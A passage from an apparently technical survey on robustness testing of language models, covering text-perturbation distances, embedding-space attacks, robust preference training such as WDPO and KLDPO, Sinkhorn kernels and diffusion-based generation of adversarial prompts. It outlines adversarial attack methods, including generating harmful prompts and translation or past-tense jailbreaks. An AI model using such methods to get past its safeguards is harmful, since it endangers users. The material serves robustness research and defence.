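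Recent work also tests the measures. *SAGE* (2025) takes academic papers, laws and news articles, makes three harmless changes to each (such as typos) and three that alter the content (such as negation), and adds a summary. A good measure should put the harmless versions closest to the original, the summary next and the altered versions furthest away. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) compare how similar two sentences look before and after a language model takes context into account. Their measure separated synonym swaps from random word swaps better than the alternatives they tried. Random word swaps are an easier test than negation, though, because they usually change the topic too.

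*perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites prompts without changing their meaning, used a language model to judge whether the texts in each of 313 pairs were equivalent. Cosine similarity between embeddings tracked the judge's verdicts, but edit distance was almost unrelated to them. This result doesn't show that embeddings handle negation well, because the service was not designed to reverse meanings. The two kinds of distance measure different things, so *perturber* reports edit distance alongside the verdicts, since a verdict of equivalence proves little if the texts are nearly identical.

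### Repairs and their costs

The cleanest fix is to set the distance to infinity for any change that alters the correct answer. But the tester must then know the correct answer for every text in the search. People cannot read millions of candidates, so a model has to judge them. *LBA* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to check whether its attack succeeded by altering the meaning. A judge inside the search has the same weakness as an embedding, because the search will favour texts that the judge gets wrong.

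Using a list of permitted synonyms for each word takes less work. The list excludes "not", but it also excludes typos and most paraphrases, including "I liked the movie". How well it preserves the label depends on which synonyms it contains. For every attack tested in *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. The study also concludes that the top 50 or so suggestions from a masked language model need a further limit on word similarity.

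Morris and colleagues found that most of the fragility TextFooler appeared to reveal depended on where such limits were set. They raised its minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. People then agreed, on average, that the changed texts kept their meaning, but the attack's success rate on five data sets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On one set of film reviews, changing the search method moved the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, while the stricter limits moved it by about 80.

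Strict limits remove false errors, but they also remove real ones that a looser search would have found, so it would be premature to conclude that the models are robust. For example, a threshold of 0.98 would have rejected Cao's near-perfect paraphrase under all nine embedding models, though none of the nine is the encoder that Morris and colleagues used.

Another option is to score fluency with a language model. The distance should count the drop in fluency from the old text to the new one, because counting the new text's fluency alone would put an unchanged text at a nonzero distance from itself. A fluency score removes garbled texts, but it still allows fluent edits that change the label, such as one that produces "The film was bad." The results for BAE and CLARE suggest that choosing words that fit the context does little to preserve the label. Checking grammar also seems to filter out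 little. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar checker, the attack's success rate on the film reviews rose from 10.6% to 11.6%, compared with 52.9% when they removed only the limit on word similarity.

Costs can also be mixed. If each word edit has a cost of 1 and a judged change of meaning adds 10, the negation has a cost of 11 and the paraphrase 4, so the paraphrase is now closer to the original, as it should be. *TPO* similarly combines a cost for changing a prompt with a cost for flipping the preference attached to it, which allows labels to change as well as prompts. A mixed cost need not be a metric, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) bases its method on costs that are not metrics. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the value 10 and that the radius is no longer a simple count of edits, which makes it harder to picture.

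### Which costs allow proofs

Synonym lists are the easiest to prove things about, because the text keeps its length and each position has only a few possible words. A verifier can draw a box around those words' embeddings and compute, layer by layer, the range of outputs the network could give. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the list is essential because, if any word could replace any other, the box at each position would cover the whole vocabulary and the boxes together would cover every text of that length.

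This method fails on insertions and deletions because they change the length of the text. Huang and colleagues note that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer holds once a single word is inserted. Other methods can certify some classifiers for a small edit distance, but the certified label can be wrong. If a classifier correctly labels "The film was good" as positive and is certified for any one-word edit, it must also label "The film was not good" as positive.

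When distance is measured with embeddings, fluency scores or judges, a tester can realistically only search for failures, not prove that none exist. For example, the texts within a given cosine distance are too many to check one by one and don't form a simple box, so a proof would have to bound the embedding model's behaviour as well as the classifier's.

If a mixed cost is edit distance plus a surcharge that is never negative, every move has at least as high a cost as under edit distance alone. The mixed-cost ball therefore lies inside the edit-distance ball of the same radius, and any upper bound proved for edit distance still holds. The bound may be loose, because it also covers the negations that the surcharge was meant to exclude.

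## Can the test be run on embeddings instead of text?

A language model first looks up an embedding, a vector of real numbers, for each token, and everything it computes after that is continuous. A tester can start from the embeddings of a test text and vary them freely, which makes gradients, transport maps and the dual bound usable again. But most vectors are not the embedding of any token, so the worst case may not correspond to any text.

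### What the relaxation proves

Write φ(x) for the list of embeddings of a text x, and extend the loss ℓ to any list of vectors of the same length. Let the ground cost between two texts be the squared distance between their embeddings. For any transport price λ,

$$\max_{v}\big(\ell(v)-\lambda|v-\varphi(x)|^2\big)\ \ge\ \max_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\lambda|\varphi(z)-\varphi(x)|^2\big),$$

where v ranges over all lists of vectors and z over texts with as many tokens as x. The inequality holds because every embedded text is one of the candidates on the left. Averaging the left-hand side over P and adding λδ² therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case over texts. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, which change the number of vectors.

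The bound can be loose. Suppose every test text is the same single token, embedded at 0 on a line, and the only other tokens are at 1 and 2. The loss at v is v(2 − v), so it is 1 at the middle token and 0 at the other two. An order-2 radius of 0.4 limits the average squared distance moved to 0.16. If probability can move only to other texts, the worst case puts 16% of it on the token at 1, for an expected loss of 0.16. If it can move to any vector on the line, the worst case puts all of it at 0.4, where the loss is 0.64.

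Gradient ascent finds the true maximum here, but on a network's penalised loss it may stop at a lower peak. If it stops at a value of 0.4, that is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value of the best text. The best text may have a value of 0.6, near a peak the search missed, or only 0.1, because no token lies near the peak it found.

A smaller set of vectors gives a tighter bound, as long as it still contains every embedded text. The smallest convex set that does so lets each position hold any weighted average of token embeddings. If the penalised loss is convex on this set, its maximum is at a corner, which is an actual text, so the relaxation is exact. But convexity requires the loss to curve upwards at least as fast as the penalty curves downwards. This is roughly the opposite of the condition that guarantees a single peak for gradient ascent to find, and a convex function can have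 a separate peak at every corner.

### A harmful vector without a harmful text

To convert the moved vectors back into text, a tester can replace each one with the nearest token embedding. As with one-hot vectors, short moves round back to the original token. If the nearest other token is at distance 1, every move shorter than 0.5 rounds back. In the example above, the worst vector is at 0.4, so rounding returns it to the original token. The loss drops from 0.64 to zero, and the tester misses the harmful token at 1.

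Longer texts make this worse, because the search can spread the allowed distance over many positions. If each of 50 vectors moves by 0.49, the total squared distance is about 12. That total would allow twelve substitutions at distance 1 each, but rounding the moved vectors returns the original text.

A long move can also fail if it points the wrong way. Moving at right angles to the line between two tokens never brings a vector closer to the second token than to the first. In a space with 768 dimensions, a move in a random direction typically covers only about 1/28 of its length towards any particular neighbour, so it would have to be about 14 units long to get halfway to a neighbour at distance 1. Nothing makes a gradient point towards a token, although its direction isn't random.

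To get a valid lower bound, the tester must therefore measure the loss and the distance on the rounded texts, not on the vectors.

### Replacing the search with a gradient

For small radii, a formula can replace the search over vectors. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of x, and let Δ(x) be the distance and direction in which they move. The expected loss rises by about the average of g·Δ. Since the average of |Δ|² is at most δ², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

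$$\mathbb{E}_P[g\cdot\Delta]\ \le\ \delta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P|g|^2}.$$

The two sides are equal when each text moves along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\delta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P|g|^2}.$$

Bai and colleagues give this result, and the map that attains it, for Wasserstein distances of any order above 1. They assume that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The error then shrinks faster than δ, but the formula can be too high or too low, so it is not a certificate. In the earlier normal-distribution example, it gives 1 + 2δ, while the true worst case is (1 + δ)². At radius 0.5, the formula gives 2 and the true worst case is 2.25.

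For the three-token example, the formula gives 2δ.

| Radius | Worst case over texts | Worst case over vectors | Gradient formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

As the radius δ shrinks, the formula becomes accurate for vectors but overstates the worst case over texts by a growing factor, which reaches 20 at radius 0.1. This happens generally because, if every other text is at least a distance r away, at most a share δ²/r² of the probability can move. The worst-case loss over texts then rises at most in proportion to δ², while the gradient term rises in proportion to δ. The formula can also understate the worst case, because the gradient term is zero when the loss is flat around the original embedding, even if the loss is high at another token.

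### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training on embeddings uses the same relaxation to train a model. It moves the embeddings of each training text in a direction that makes the model do worse, then updates the model to do better on the moved vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied it to text classifiers in 2016, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues reported that training chat models against embedding attacks also made them more resistant to attacks that use real tokens, although the relaxation doesn't guarantee this.

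This kind of training usually gives every text the same limit, which corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of infinite order. With that distance, the penalty in the general formula of Bai and colleagues is δ times the mean length of the gradient, rather than δ times its root mean square length. If two texts have gradients of length 0 and 2, the penalty is δ when the limit applies to each text and about 1.41δ when it applies to the average across texts.

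The range of text an embedding radius covers depends on the distances between tokens. If each permitted substitute is within distance D of the original word, k substitutions move the text's embedding by at most D√k. A proof that the model's answer stays the same within distance 2 would therefore cover any four permitted substitutions when D = 1. A failed embedding attack at distance 2 is weaker evidence, because the attack may have missed a point where the answer changes.

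### Wasserstein DPO and its Kullback-Leibler variant

Some recent methods for training language models on human preferences replace the embedding search with the gradient formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses triples of a prompt s, a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, through the score

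$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w|s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l|s)}.$$

The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β sets how strongly the score h counts. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response relatively more likely.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst-case expected DPO loss instead:

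$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\,:\,D(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

Here z contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. D is a Wasserstein distance in Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (relative entropy) in KLDPO.

WDPO adds the gradient penalty to the ordinary loss. Tokens enter the model as integers, which have no gradient, so Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer. Large training runs split the data into very small batches, and a root-mean-square gradient is noisy on so few examples. Xu and colleagues therefore use the squared gradient length of each example instead, reasoning that a number above 1 is larger than its square root. This replacement is an upper bound on the original penalty only when the mean squared gradient is at least 1. If the mean is 0.25, the original penalty is 0.5δ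 and the replacement is 0.25δ.

The theorem behind the penalty also assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. A radius that shrinks this way suits sampling error better than a lasting change in what users prefer.

KLDPO reweights examples and leaves their text unchanged. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), so a lower τ puts more emphasis on examples with a high loss. In the experiments on Llama models, β was 0.01, so near the start of training a difference of 1 in h changes the loss by about 0.005. At τ = 0.005, the lowest setting in the experiments, this multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. A difference of 10 in h multiplies it by about 22,000, so a few examples could dominate a batch.

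In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then scored its output with an increasing weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In the second experiment, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a model that scores responses on qualities such as honesty and coherence. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five objectives tested.

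In these experiments, the shift changes which of two responses counts as better. The WDPO penalty doesn't directly represent this shift, because it uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the prompt and responses, not the label. WDPO may have helped because penalising gradients discourages overfitting in general.

The third experiment used preferences based on ArmoRM's overall score and tested the models on six public benchmarks. The table shows results for four of them. The number after each method's name is its penalty weight (WDPO) or τ (KLDPO).

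| Model size | Training | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | WDPO, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | KLDPO, 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion | WDPO, 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3 billion | KLDPO, 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
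| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | KLDPO, 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

On the other two benchmarks, all the methods in the table were within 0.02 of DPO. WDPO's gains are modest and mostly in instruction following. KLDPO's are larger, but its multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on the largest model. Ordinary DPO left that model worse at mathematics than the smallest one. DPO may therefore have damaged the model, and part of KLDPO's advantage may come from avoiding that damage. Xu and colleagues did not train the largest model with WDPO, which needs a second gradient computation at every step.

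These experiments compare training methods on a few chosen shifts. They don't search for the worst distribution in the ball, so they don't show how badly the trained models could do there.

### Online alignment

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the same idea to a model that generates its own training data. In each round, the current model writes two responses to a prompt and a reward function scores them. The update fits the change in the model's log-probabilities to the difference in reward. For a step size η, the loss is

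$$\Big(\tfrac1\eta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(a_1|s)}{\pi_t(a_1|s)}-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(a_2|s)}{\pi_t(a_2|s)}\Big]-\big[r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and r is the reward. The Wasserstein version adds the same gradient penalty as WDPO, without squaring it.

Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the convergence proof for WDPO. The proof shows that the loss measured on a sample is close to the true robust loss for any fixed set of model parameters, but then applies this result to the trained parameters, which depend on the sample. Sahu and Wells supply the missing step for their own method. They also prove that, under further conditions, the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the WDPO analysis.

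Both theories describe a text by a known feature vector of length at most 1, and assume that the log-probability of a response is linear in these features, apart from a normalising term. They also assume that the two responses differ in every direction of feature space, for every distribution in the ball. This limits the radius, because the assumption fails if the radius is large enough to turn each pair into two copies of the same response. The guarantees apply to the exact worst-case objective, which the gradient penalty only approximates.

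In the fear-and-anger experiment, the Wasserstein version was more stable than WDPO as the preferences shifted. But the most stable method reweights the examples using the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two sets of weights differ. As with KLDPO, reweighting existing texts did at least as well as penalising sensitivity to their embeddings.

### In-context learning under task shift

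In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study it under Wasserstein shift, but with numerical inputs in place of text. Each task is a vector β of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The prompt contains N pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y is x·β plus noise. The ball contains other distributions of β, so the shift changes the tasks and there is nothing to round. The model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the usual exponential weights. The bound on its worst-case error is

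$$\text{error without shift}+C_1\,\delta\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt N}+O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

where m is the dimension of each attention head. On this basis, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the radius a model can tolerate grows in proportion to √m, and that the number of extra examples it needs grows in proportion to δ². In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable radius grew roughly as m to the power 0.45.

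The link to model size depends on a further assumption about how attention heads scale. The proof treats the trained model as equivalent to ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and bounds how much its predictions change when β changes. That bound doesn't contain m, and the factor √(d/m) enters only later, through the scaling assumption.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping some of the labels in the prompt's examples. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond exactly to a Wasserstein ball. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters kept their accuracy above 70% until the share of flipped labels reached 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. The last two figures exceed the stated maximum share of 0.5, and it is unclear how they arose. A model that stays accurate when most of the labels are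 wrong is probably relying on what it learned in training, not on the examples. Larger models didn't always tolerate more flipped labels. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Text autoencoders

An autoencoder for text would avoid rounding, because its decoder turns any moved code into text. Experiments with FlowDRO and with the 2025 algorithm of Cheng and colleagues moved codes this way, but only for images.

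The continuous theory doesn't transfer easily, because a decoder that always picks the most likely token changes its output only in jumps. The loss on the decoded text is therefore flat in the code v except at those jumps. At the starting code, the gradients of the loss and the transport penalty are normally both zero, so a particle that follows gradients never moves, even if a much more harmful text is nearby. The flat regions also violate the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which allows a zero gradient only at the maximum.

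The search could instead attack a classifier that takes codes as input, as Cheng and colleagues did with images, but it would then find the worst case for that classifier, not for the text model. Another option is to give the text model an average of token embeddings, weighted by the decoder's probability for each token. This restores the gradient but also brings back vectors that match no token.

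An upper bound over codes covers only the texts that the decoder produces from codes in the ball. To cover all texts within one edit of the original, the tester would have to show that each comes from a code within a known distance of the original code. Training an encoder to reproduce text does not guarantee this, and the encoder may place a sentence far from the same sentence with a typo.

Lower bounds are easier, because the tester can run the model on the decoded texts, as long as the labels are still correct. The edit distance between the decoded texts and the originals must include the autoencoder's own errors. If decoding an unmoved code changes two words per text on average, the search starts with two edits of its budget already used. Running the model on texts decoded from unmoved codes shows how much of the added loss comes from the autoencoder alone.

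## Can worst-case texts be generated directly?

A tester can avoid rounding altogether by working with texts throughout. The object to look for is then a transport kernel, which rewrites text x as text z with probability q(z|x). The penalised objective is

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(\cdot|x)}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda c(x,z)\big].$$

Every z is an actual text, and a kernel can split a text's probability when a fixed radius requires it. The main difficulty is finding a good q.

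### Searching for edits or training a rewriter

A tester can search the possible edits of each text separately, but every new text then needs a new search.

The alternative is to train a language model as a rewriter. It takes x as input and generates z one token at a time, and its weights φ determine the probability of every possible rewrite. After training, it can rewrite new texts, as the transport network of Cheng and colleagues does for images.

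This training doesn't need a gradient with respect to tokens. If the reward is r(x,z) = ℓ(z) − λc(x,z), then

$$\nabla_\varphi\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\varphi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\varphi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,z)\,\nabla_\varphi\log q_\varphi(z|x)\big].$$

The rewriter samples rewrites, the tester computes their rewards, and the update makes rewrites with above-average rewards more likely. The update uses only the values of the loss and the ground cost, not their gradients, so the ground cost can be an edit distance and the tested model can be a black box.

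Suppose a text has only three versions: the original, a rewrite with one edit and a rewrite with two. Their losses are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Subtracting a penalty of λ = 0.4 per edit gives rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best kernel always makes one edit. Suppose also that the rewriter computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per version. The gradient for each score is then the version's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the three versions start with equal probabilities, the gradient for the one-edit version is 0.022. If the original starts at 98% and each rewrite at 1%, that gradient is only 0.001. A rewriter that stays close to the original texts therefore learns slowly at first, because it rarely samples a harmful edit, and it may never sample one when only a few edits in millions are harmful.

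A rewriter can apply what it learns from one text to others, while a search on a single text can find weaknesses specific to that text. A search can also provide training examples for the rewriter, and it can start from the rewriter's output.

As with the transport network, running the rewriter on fresh texts from P gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss at the measured average cost. This bound is subject to sampling error and assumes that the labels are still correct after rewriting.

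### Adding entropy to the worst case

Apart from ties, the best kernel for the penalised objective sends each text to a single rewrite, even if the model fails on many others. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, spread the probability out by adding a relative-entropy term to the Wasserstein distance:

$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\Big[c(x,z)+\varepsilon\log\frac{\pi(x,z)}{P(x)\,\nu(z)}\Big].$$

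Here π is a coupling of P and Q, and ν is a reference measure. For discrete data, ν can give every possible text the same weight. The added term is larger when the coupling sends each text to only a few destinations. Wang and colleagues prove strong duality for this distance without requiring P to have a density or the loss to be continuous.

The dual again separates into one problem per text. With τ = λε, each problem is to choose probabilities q(z) that maximise

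$$\sum_z q(z)\Big[r(z)-\tau\log\frac{q(z)}{\nu(z)}\Big].$$

Let q*(z) = ν(z)exp(r(z)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into τ log Z minus τ times the relative entropy of q with respect to q*. The relative entropy is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the best kernel is

$$q^*(z|x)\ \propto\ \nu(z)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda c(x,z)}{\tau}\Big).$$

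For the text with three versions, let ν be uniform and τ = 0.1. The exponents are 1, 2 and 1, which give weights of 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the expected loss is about 0.56. The average number of edits is 1. The kernel that always makes one edit has the same average and a loss of 0.6. At this radius, spreading the probability lowers the loss by about 0.04 but produces two harmful rewrites instead of one.

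| τ | Original | One edit | Two edits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

As τ shrinks, the kernel approaches the one that always picks the best rewrite, and Wang and colleagues show that the dual approaches the ordinary Wasserstein dual.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) puts the entropy term in the objective instead of the distance, so the tester sets τ directly. With the Sinkhorn distance, the tester sets ε (0.25 in the example), so τ changes whenever λ does.

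Wang and colleagues show that a Sinkhorn ball consists of all kernels within a certain average relative entropy of a noise kernel, whose probabilities are proportional to ν(z)exp(−c(x,z)/ε). In the example, the noise kernel leaves the text unchanged about 98.2% of the time, makes one edit 1.8% of the time and two edits 0.03% of the time. The ball is centred on the resulting noisy version of P rather than on P itself, and the smallest non-empty ball contains only that noisy version. A Sinkhorn radius therefore doesn't measure the average number of edits, which a tester should report separately.

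### Why a uniform reference fails on real texts

The example has only one rewrite for each number of edits, but the earlier 50-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has millions. At λ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, each substitution multiplies a rewrite's weight by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, but there are 49,999 ways to replace each token. If we ignore the loss, replacing a token is about 916 times as likely as keeping it, so the kernel replaces nearly every token at random.

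The loss is too weak to prevent this. If it lies between 0 and 1, it can change a rewrite's weight by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while two positions contribute a factor of about 840,000. Ignoring the loss, τ must be below about 0.027 for the kernel to average at most one substitution per text.

A better reference would favour plausible rewrites. For example, ν could be a language model's distribution over paraphrases of x. The reference would then depend on x, but Wang and colleagues' theorem still applies if every text has positive probability. Using ν(z|x) is equivalent to using a uniform reference and adding −ε log ν(z|x) to the ground cost, a term that is larger for less likely paraphrases.

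The objective is the reward minus τ times the relative entropy between the rewriter and the paraphraser. People often use a penalty of this form when training language models with rewards, so existing tools can train the rewriter. But the paraphraser limits what the test can find. For example, if the paraphraser almost never makes typos, the test will probably miss failures that typos cause.

### Drawing samples from the kernel

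Computing Z requires a sum over all possible texts, which is impossible in practice, so a tester needs a way to sample without computing Z. For continuous inputs, Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses Langevin dynamics, which moves each particle a small step uphill on its penalised loss and then adds a small random push. Removing the push leaves the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues, whose guarantee requires a large transport penalty λ. The push lets Wang replace that requirement with a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on the target distribution that makes the random process approach that distribution quickly and can hold even when the penalised loss has several peaks.

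Wang proves that an algorithm for training a robust model that does a separate sampling run for each model update reaches an approximate stationary point after on the order of 1/ϱ⁶ gradient evaluations, where ϱ is the required accuracy. A faster algorithm moves the particles and the model together and needs on the order of 1/ϱ⁴ iterations, but the proof assumes infinitely many particles.

The Metropolis algorithm is a similar random search over tokens. At each step it proposes a random edit and accepts it if the penalised loss rises. If the penalised loss falls by an amount a, it accepts the edit with probability exp(−a/τ). If each edit is as likely to be proposed as its reversal, the algorithm eventually samples from q* under a uniform reference. The algorithm uses only ratios of weights, so Z cancels.

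The Metropolis algorithm can also accept a harmless first edit. In the earlier review that takes two edits to flip, the first edit lowers the penalised loss by 0.4, which stops a greedy search. At τ = 0.1, the Metropolis algorithm accepts this edit about 1.8% of the time, but it must first propose a useful edit from millions of possible substitutions. Ksenofontov and Korotin describe this kind of sampling as a separate challenge in large discrete spaces.

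### Discrete diffusion and Schrödinger bridges

A flow, as in FlowDRO, moves a point to its destination in many small steps. Discrete diffusion models also work in many steps, but at each step every token has a chance of changing to another. To train such a model, developers randomly change tokens in real texts and train a neural network to reverse the changes. The network can then turn random tokens into text.

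A Schrödinger bridge instead connects two data distributions, p₀ and p₁. It requires a reference process, such as one in which each token stays the same with probability 1 − γ at every step and otherwise changes to a different token chosen at random. The bridge is the process with the lowest relative entropy with respect to this reference among all processes that start at p₀ and end at p₁. Because its steps are random, it can turn the same starting text into different final texts, so it defines a kernel rather than a map.

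*Entering the Era of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Aramayo Carrasco, Ksenofontov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bridge's start and end points solve an entropy-regularised transport problem. The ground cost is −log q_ref(z|x), where q_ref(z|x) is the probability that the reference process turns x into z. If the reference process changes tokens at random, this cost rises by a fixed amount for each position that differs, so it orders rewrites by Hamming distance. The increase is about 4 per position in one of the paper's settings, with 50 categories, 128 steps and γ = 0.005. The bridge cannot insert or delete tokens because the number of positions is fixed.

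Ksenofontov and Korotin developed Categorical Schrödinger Bridge Matching (CSBM) to find the bridge from samples. It first pairs samples from p₀ with samples from p₁, for example at random, and uses the reference process to fill in the steps between them. A network then learns to predict the end point from an intermediate state, without seeing the starting point. Running the network produces new pairs, and the procedure repeats. Ksenofontov and Korotin prove that the exact version converges to the bridge on any finite space.

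The largest experiment turned pictures of men's faces into pictures of women's faces. An autoencoder represented each picture as 256 codes, each from a set of 1,024. CSBM scored 10.60 on Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). Two methods for continuous data scored 16.86 and 24.06. But CSBM used 100 intermediate steps, while the better of the other two used 3. The other experiments used two-dimensional points and coloured digits, so none of the experiments tested the method on text.

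The network also predicts each position separately. If a text could equally end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", separate predictions produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Using more steps reduces the problem, because later predictions can take earlier changes into account. A stress test may depend on getting combinations of edits right, since some models fail only when two particular edits are made together.

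### A benchmark with known answers

To measure how accurately these methods find the bridge, Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues built problems with known solutions. They choose a starting distribution p₀ and a positive function v, and define the kernel

$$q^*(z|x)\ \propto\ v(z)\,q_{\text{ref}}(z|x).$$

They then take p₁ to be the distribution this kernel produces from p₀ and prove that the kernel gives the bridge between the two. The table shows results for the reference process with γ = 0.005. The score compares the learned distribution at each position, given the starting point, with the true one, and a perfect score is 1.

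| Method | 2 positions | 16 positions | 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the starting point | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Solve each position separately | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CSBM, 64 steps | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DLightSB | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

At 64 positions, CSBM does worse than a simple method that treats each position as a separate problem. Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues designed DLightSB around the same formula as the benchmark, so they caution that its high scores are weaker evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. With a different reference process, in which a category usually changes to a nearby one, CSBM scored 0.89 at 64 positions. That process assumes the categories have an order, which tokens don't. A text model may also have tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position, compared with 50 in the benchmark.

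### The missing second distribution

All these methods learn from samples of both p₀ and p₁. In a stress test, p₀ is P and p₁ is the worst-case distribution, which the tester is trying to find. Wang notes the same difference between generative models, which learn from samples of their target, and distributionally robust optimisation, which has no target in advance.

If v(z) = exp(ℓ(z)/τ) and q_ref(z|x) is proportional to ν(z)exp(−λc(x,z)/τ), the benchmark's kernel is the Sinkhorn kernel. The entropy-regularised worst case is therefore a Schrödinger bridge from P to the worst-case distribution. In an ordinary bridge problem, we have samples from the target distribution p₁ but don't know v, whereas in a stress test we can compute v for any text by running the model but have no samples from p₁.

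Knowing v is enough to sample from the kernel if v has a simple form. In the benchmark, v is a sum of K products with one factor per position. With D positions and S categories each, there are S^D possible sequences, but the number of operations needed to sample one is only proportional to KDS. A language model's loss generally can't be written this way with a manageable K.

The bridge can also be built step by step without samples from p₁. The probability of each change is its probability under the reference process, multiplied by φ after the change and divided by φ before it, where φ is the average of v over the texts the reference process might end at. This average is hard to estimate when failures are rare. At τ = 0.1, a text with a loss of 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of a text with a loss of 0. If one text in 22,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, that text contributes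 about half the average, but a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 96% of the time.

A search for harmful texts provides pairs of original and harmful texts, so training an ordinary rewriter on those pairs would be simpler than training a bridge to the harmful texts. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) covers bridges on discrete spaces, and also bridges that sample from a distribution without examples, using only a formula for the relative weights of its points. A worst-case text generator would need a bridge with both properties.

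### Distributional Adversarial Training

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion language model to generate harmful inputs, though to train a chat model rather than to stress-test it. They point out that a safety-trained model may resist a complicated attack but comply when someone translates the same harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They argue that training on a fixed set of prompts covers too little of the language people might use.

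Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model. Because this model learns prompts and responses together, it can start from a harmful response and generate prompts that might lead to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the model they were training. They then trained that model to refuse these 1,600 prompts while an attack altered the prompts' embeddings. A penalty kept the trained model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

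They tested the trained models on 100 behaviours with five kinds of attack, including one that uses prompts from a diffusion model. An automated judge decided whether each response was harmful. The last column shows how often the models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

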